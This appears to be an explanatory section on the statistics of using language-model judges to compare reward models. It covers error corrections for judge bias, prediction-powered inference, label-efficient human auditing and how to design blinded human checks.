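Newer judges still have trouble with such votes. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, tested seven models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, on Chatbot Arena comparisons. None was accurate enough for the paper's correction for judge errors to give a more precise estimate than counting human votes alone. A judge that errs equally often in both directions would need to agree with about 85% of the human votes.

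### Agreement on single pairs and on rankings

A judge that is often wrong about single pairs can still rank systems well. In PPE, GPT-4o's ranking of the 20 models had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the voters' ranking. The second version of Gemini 1.5 Pro matched slightly fewer votes than GPT-4o, but its ranking had a correlation of 0.97.

As with the Gemma-based Skywork reward model, random errors largely cancel out over many comparisons. Each model in PPE appears in about 1,600 comparisons. Suppose people prefer a model to its opponents 60% of the time and the judge matches their choices 68% of the time, with random errors. The model's win rate under the judge would be about 53.6%. With 1,600 comparisons, the standard error is 1.25 percentage points, so the model's lead over 50% is nearly three standard errors.

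If people prefer the model only 52% of the time, its win rate with the same judge would be 50.7%. That 0.7-point lead is about half a standard error, and detecting it reliably would take about 38,000 comparisons. A one-point bias in the judge would shift the result by more than the real difference does, and more comparisons wouldn't remove that bias. A rank correlation of 0.96 among 20 models of varied quality is therefore weak evidence that the judge can separate the outputs of two nearly equal reward models.

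Lee and colleagues found that judges can rank models incorrectly even when the gaps are larger. They used votes on six early chatbots whose human win rates were at least 5.8 points apart, and tried to recover the human ranking from each of 100 random samples of the data. GPT-4.1's verdicts produced the exact human ranking in 86 samples, Claude Haiku 4.5's in seven, and Gemini 3 Flash's in none.

A language-model judge can miss a large difference between two methods. Wang and colleagues compared two ways of having a language model improve its own answers. PIT learns from preference data what counts as an improvement, while Self-Refine prompts the model to criticise and rewrite its answer. On the HH dataset, GPT-4 slightly favoured Self-Refine, by 42.2% to 38.3%, but people favoured PIT by 47.1% to 23.5%.

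GPT-4's small lead for Self-Refine is well within the error for 128 prompts. But PIT's lead over Self-Refine was 27 points larger when people judged than when GPT-4 did, a difference of about 2.7 standard errors if we treat the two samples as independent. Wang and colleagues attribute the disagreement to GPT-4 favoring long, detailed answers, which Self-Refine tends to write. Of the three language models they tested, GPT-4 agreed with the HH labels most often, but its agreement rate did not indicate that it would differ from people on this comparison.

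### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a formal test of whether a judge can replace a human rater. At least three people label the same sample of items. The test leaves out one person at a time and compares that person with the judge, using the remaining people's labels as the standard.

For example, suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe rate 100 pairs, and Ana is left out. On one pair, Ben and Chloe both choose the first answer. The judge and Ana each get credit if they also choose it. Over all 100 pairs, the judge might get credit on 82 and Ana on 80. The calculation is then repeated, leaving out Ben and then Chloe.

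For each person, a significance test checks whether the judge's score is higher than that person's score minus an allowance, such as 0.1 or 0.2. The allowance reflects how much cheaper the judge is, so it can be larger when the alternative is an expensive expert. The judge passes overall if, after a correction for multiple tests, it passes the test against at least half of the people.

This is a fairer standard than a fixed agreement rate, because the judge has to match only what a person achieves on the same items. For the same reason, the test is easy to pass when the raters are careless. Its main weakness for the running example is that it treats all errors alike. A judge could match the average rater and still make most of its mistakes in favour of the new reward model, which would affect the win rate more than a few extra random errors.

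### Correcting the win rate for the judge's errors

Suppose the team has trained a policy with each reward model. On 2,000 prompts, the judge prefers the new policy's answer 53% of the time, with no ties. People have also judged a random 300 of the pairs, so the team can estimate how often the judge errs in each direction.

Sensitivity is the probability that the judge picks the new policy's answer when people prefer it, and specificity is the probability that it picks the old policy's answer when people prefer that one. If $\theta$ is the win rate that people would give the new policy, the judge will report

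$$p = \theta \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-\theta)(1 - \text{specificity})$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives the correction that Lee and colleagues recommend, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{p + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

With a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.66, the result is

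$$\hat\theta = \frac{0.53 + 0.66 - 1}{0.70 + 0.66 - 1} = \frac{0.19}{0.36} = 0.53$$

The correction appears to change nothing because two errors happen to cancel. Random mistakes move the judge's win rate towards 50%, which makes the new policy look worse than it is. The judge also slightly favours the new policy's answers, which makes it look better. If the two policies were equally good, the judge would give the new one a win rate of 52%.

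Small changes in the error rates therefore have a large effect on the corrected win rate. It would be 58% if sensitivity and specificity were both 0.68, and 64% if the two original values were swapped. Three hundred labels are too few to distinguish these cases, because each rate is estimated from about 150 of them and has a standard error of nearly four points.

Lee and colleagues include this uncertainty in the variance of the corrected win rate:

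$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\hat\theta)^2\,\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \hat\theta^2\,\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0 + q_1 - 1)^2}$$

Here $q_1$ is the sensitivity, $q_0$ is the specificity, and $n$ is the number of judged prompts. Human labels favour the new policy $m_1$ times and the old policy $m_0$ times. With 150 labels favouring each policy, the standard error is 0.081. The 95% interval runs from 37% to 69%, so the new policy could be much worse or much better than the old one.

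The 300 human votes alone would give a standard error of 0.029. The correction has a much larger standard error because it uses the votes only to estimate the judge's error rates, not the win rate itself. Dividing by 0.36 then nearly triples every error. Judging more prompts hardly helps, since the standard error would still be 0.075 with an unlimited number.

Lee and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini to estimate the win rates of the six early chatbots, then corrected the estimates using a tenth of the human labels. The raw win rates were biased for all six, and the correction brought the average bias close to zero, but the 95% intervals were still 18 to 27 points wide. The correction also made rankings worse when the judge was good and the labels were few. With GPT-4.1, it lowered the share of exactly recovered rankings from 86% to 46%. When the correction used 40% of the labels, it raised the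 share from 61% to 75%.

The method can help on easier comparisons. Lee and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini as the judge to estimate GPT-4's win rate on AlpacaEval. The judge was accurate enough that, with enough judged prompts, the corrected estimate was better than one based on human votes alone.

The correction also remains valid if the labelled pairs have a different win rate from the test pairs, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The team could therefore reuse labels from an earlier comparison that meets this condition. However, a judge makes more mistakes when answers are close in quality, so error rates measured by comparing a strong policy with a weak one would be too low here. Error rates can also differ between short and long answers. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes a related method that allows for such differences between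 groups of outputs, but each group gets fewer labels as the number of groups grows.

### Prediction-powered inference

There is a better way to use the same 300 labels. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts from the human votes and uses the judge to adjust for an unrepresentative sample. A later version lets the team choose how much weight the judge gets:

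$$\hat\theta = H_{300} + \lambda\,(J_{2000} - J_{300})$$

$H_{300}$ is the new policy's win rate on the 300 labelled prompts according to people. $J_{300}$ and $J_{2000}$ are its win rates according to the judge on the same 300 prompts and on all 2,000. $\lambda$ is the weight.

Suppose people prefer the new policy's answer on 54% of the labelled prompts. The judge picks it on 56% of these but on only 53% of all prompts, so the labelled prompts probably favour the new policy by chance. With a weight of 0.36, the estimate becomes 54 − 0.36 × 3, or 52.9%. If the judge's bias towards the new policy is the same on all prompts, it cancels in the difference between $J_{2000}$ and $J_{300}$.

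The best weight is the slope of a regression of people's choices on the judge's. Here it is about 0.36, which is also the correlation $\rho$ between the two. With $m$ labels and $N$ judged prompts, the labels are then worth

$$m_{\text{effective}} = \frac{m}{1 - \rho^2\,(1 - m/N)} = \frac{300}{1 - 0.36^2 \times 0.85} \approx 337$$

The standard error falls from 0.029 to 0.027. The original method gives the judge full weight ($\lambda = 1$), and with a judge this noisy the result would be worse than ignoring the judge. The table shows how many human votes alone would give the same precision as the 300 labels under each method, assuming a win rate near 50% and equally frequent errors in both directions.

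| Judge agrees with people | Correction for error rates | Prediction-powered, full weight | Prediction-powered, best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68% | 38 | 242 | 337 |
| 75% | 83 | 300 | 381 |
| 80% | 137 | 361 | 432 |
| 85% | 223 | 455 | 514 |
| 90% | 376 | 612 | 658 |

A judge that agrees with people 68% of the time, close to GPT-4o's rate on PPE, does little to reduce the number of human labels needed. If people truly prefer the new policy 53% of the time, detecting that preference 80% of the time takes about 2,180 human votes. Even with an unlimited number of judged prompts, this judge would reduce that number by only 13%, or about 280 votes.

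Prediction-powered inference requires the labelled prompts to be a random sample of all the prompts, or a sample drawn with known probabilities. The estimate can be biased if the team labels mainly easy prompts or reuses labels from another pair of policies.

### How many labels a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction method can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. The savings in their experiments were even smaller. This limit matters most for new models, which may be better than any available judge.

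The limit applies to tests in which each answer is right or wrong, so it doesn't carry over directly to a win rate, but the formula for prediction-powered inference gives a similar result. With unlimited judged prompts, each human label counts as $1/(1-\rho^2)$ labels, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's choices and people's. For each label to count double, the correlation must be 0.71, which in a close comparison means the judge agrees with people about 85% of the time. People agreed with one another that often only when the summaries clearly differed in quality.

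A better judge may not raise the agreement rate much, because part of the disagreement comes from people. Averaging several people's votes would raise it, but the extra votes cost money.

### Choosing what people should label

Some newer methods try to reduce the number of human labels needed by asking people about the pairs where their votes are most informative. In *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) select each pair for human labeling with a probability proportional to how unpredictable the human vote is, given the verdicts of several judges. They estimate this unpredictability from earlier votes as the test goes on. To keep the result unbiased, they weight each vote by the inverse of its pair's selection probability, so a vote on a pair with a 10% chance of selection counts five times as much as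 one on a pair with a 50% chance.

On Chatbot Arena, this method needed about 870 human labels to get a confidence interval ten points wide, compared with about 1,100 for the best existing method. Both produce intervals that stay valid however often the team looks at the results, so the team can stop as soon as the interval is narrow enough. That guarantee requires more labels than an ordinary interval of the same width, which would need at most 385 human votes alone if the sample size were fixed in advance.

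Choosing which pairs people label can't reduce the number of labels much when nearly all the pairs are uncertain. If people split 90 to 10 on half the pairs and evenly on the other half, the standard deviation of a vote is 0.3 on the clear pairs and 0.5 on the disputed ones. The best plan is then to label disputed pairs only 1.7 times as often as clear ones, which requires about 6% fewer labels than random selection.

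Another approach is to accept a verdict only when the judge is confident. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (Jin, Tao and colleagues, 2026) builds on a method that prompts the judge several times, each time with examples of a different simulated person's choices, and averages the resulting probabilities. The method then uses a set of human labels to find the lowest confidence threshold at which disagreement with people is unlikely to exceed a chosen limit. The threshold has to allow for sampling error. If the judge disagrees with people on 10 of 100 confident verdicts, its true disagreement rate could still be about 16%.

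This works only if the judge agrees with people more often when it is more confident. Jin and colleagues found that this wasn't always true of GPT-4, so they trained a small neural network to rank verdicts by how likely people are to agree with them. This ranking met the target agreement levels more often.

The problem gets worse when a judge chooses among many answers. In *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had open models pick the best of 5, 10 or 20 answers on HH and three other datasets. They measured how often a higher confidence threshold led to lower agreement with people, where 0 means never and about 0.5 means confidence is uninformative. For GPT-OSS-120B on HH, this figure rose from 0.10 with five answers to 0.27 with 20. When the judge first made a shortlist and then chose from it, the figure stayed at 0.03 or lower in both steps.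 A team that wants to know which of 16 answers people would like best should therefore have the judge make a shortlist first, but a team comparing two reward models' picks needs only pairwise verdicts.

A confidence threshold can also distort a win rate. If the team drops the uncertain pairs, it measures the win rate only on pairs where the judge is confident. If people vote on the uncertain pairs and the judge decides the rest, the judge's errors still affect the win rate. For example, if the judge decides half the pairs, gets 10% of those wrong, and every error favours the new model, the errors raise that model's win rate by five points, which is more than the lead the team is looking for. People should therefore also vote on a random sample of the confident pairs.

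### A human check for the running example

The prompts should be a random sample from the intended use. People need to judge only the prompts on which the two reward models pick different answers, which is about a third of them. If the team wants more votes on pairs where two judges disagree, it has to record how likely each pair was to be selected and weight the votes accordingly.

For a fixed number of votes, one vote on each of many pairs is better than several votes on each of a few. Suppose each rater is wrong on 24.5% of pairs, the rate estimated for HH crowdworkers, and the team can pay for 900 votes. If each vote goes to a different pair, the expected lead in the running example is about 2.8 standard errors. If three people vote on each of 300 pairs and the majority decides, the expected lead is 2.2 standard errors. The majority is right more often than a single rater, but that doesn't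 make up for having a third as many pairs. More raters per pair make sense once the team has run out of prompts.

The team still needs more than one person to judge some of the pairs, to measure how well people agree. If three raters judge the same 100 pairs, the margin of error for their agreement rate is six or seven points, which is small enough to notice that the instructions are unclear. The team can also use these pairs for the alternative annotator test.

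Wang and colleagues used a simple design that works for small checks. Five people judged 170 pairs of HH answers, following the same instructions as GPT-4. Two of them rated each pair, with the answers in shuffled order. An answer won only if both raters preferred it; otherwise the pair was a tie. Counting ties as half a win makes this nearly the same as averaging all the votes.

The raters should not know which reward model picked which answer, what the judge decided, or which result the team hopes for. Frick and colleagues gave their trained policies uninformative names and hid even these until after the vote. People who worked on either reward model shouldn't rate the answers, because they may recognise the kind of answer it tends to pick. The team can also show each rater a few pairs twice, with the order reversed the second time, to check for position bias. Raters also need time to check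 facts.

For the shared-pool test, the team could skip the judge. With raters as noisy as the HH crowdworkers, the test needs about 900 votes from 2,600 prompts, or 45 hours of work at three minutes per vote. A judge that agrees with people 68% of the time would save at most 13% of the votes, or about six hours, and the team would have to spend some of that time checking the judge's biases and choosing its prompt.

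A judge is more useful when the difference is large or the team needs an answer quickly. It can compare saved versions of a policy during training and detect a collapse within an hour, long before people could rate the outputs. It can also greatly reduce the number of human votes needed on tasks where it agrees with people at least 85% of the time, such as checking answers against a reference. The team should rely mainly on human votes to decide between two reward models whose outputs differ by two or three points of win rate.
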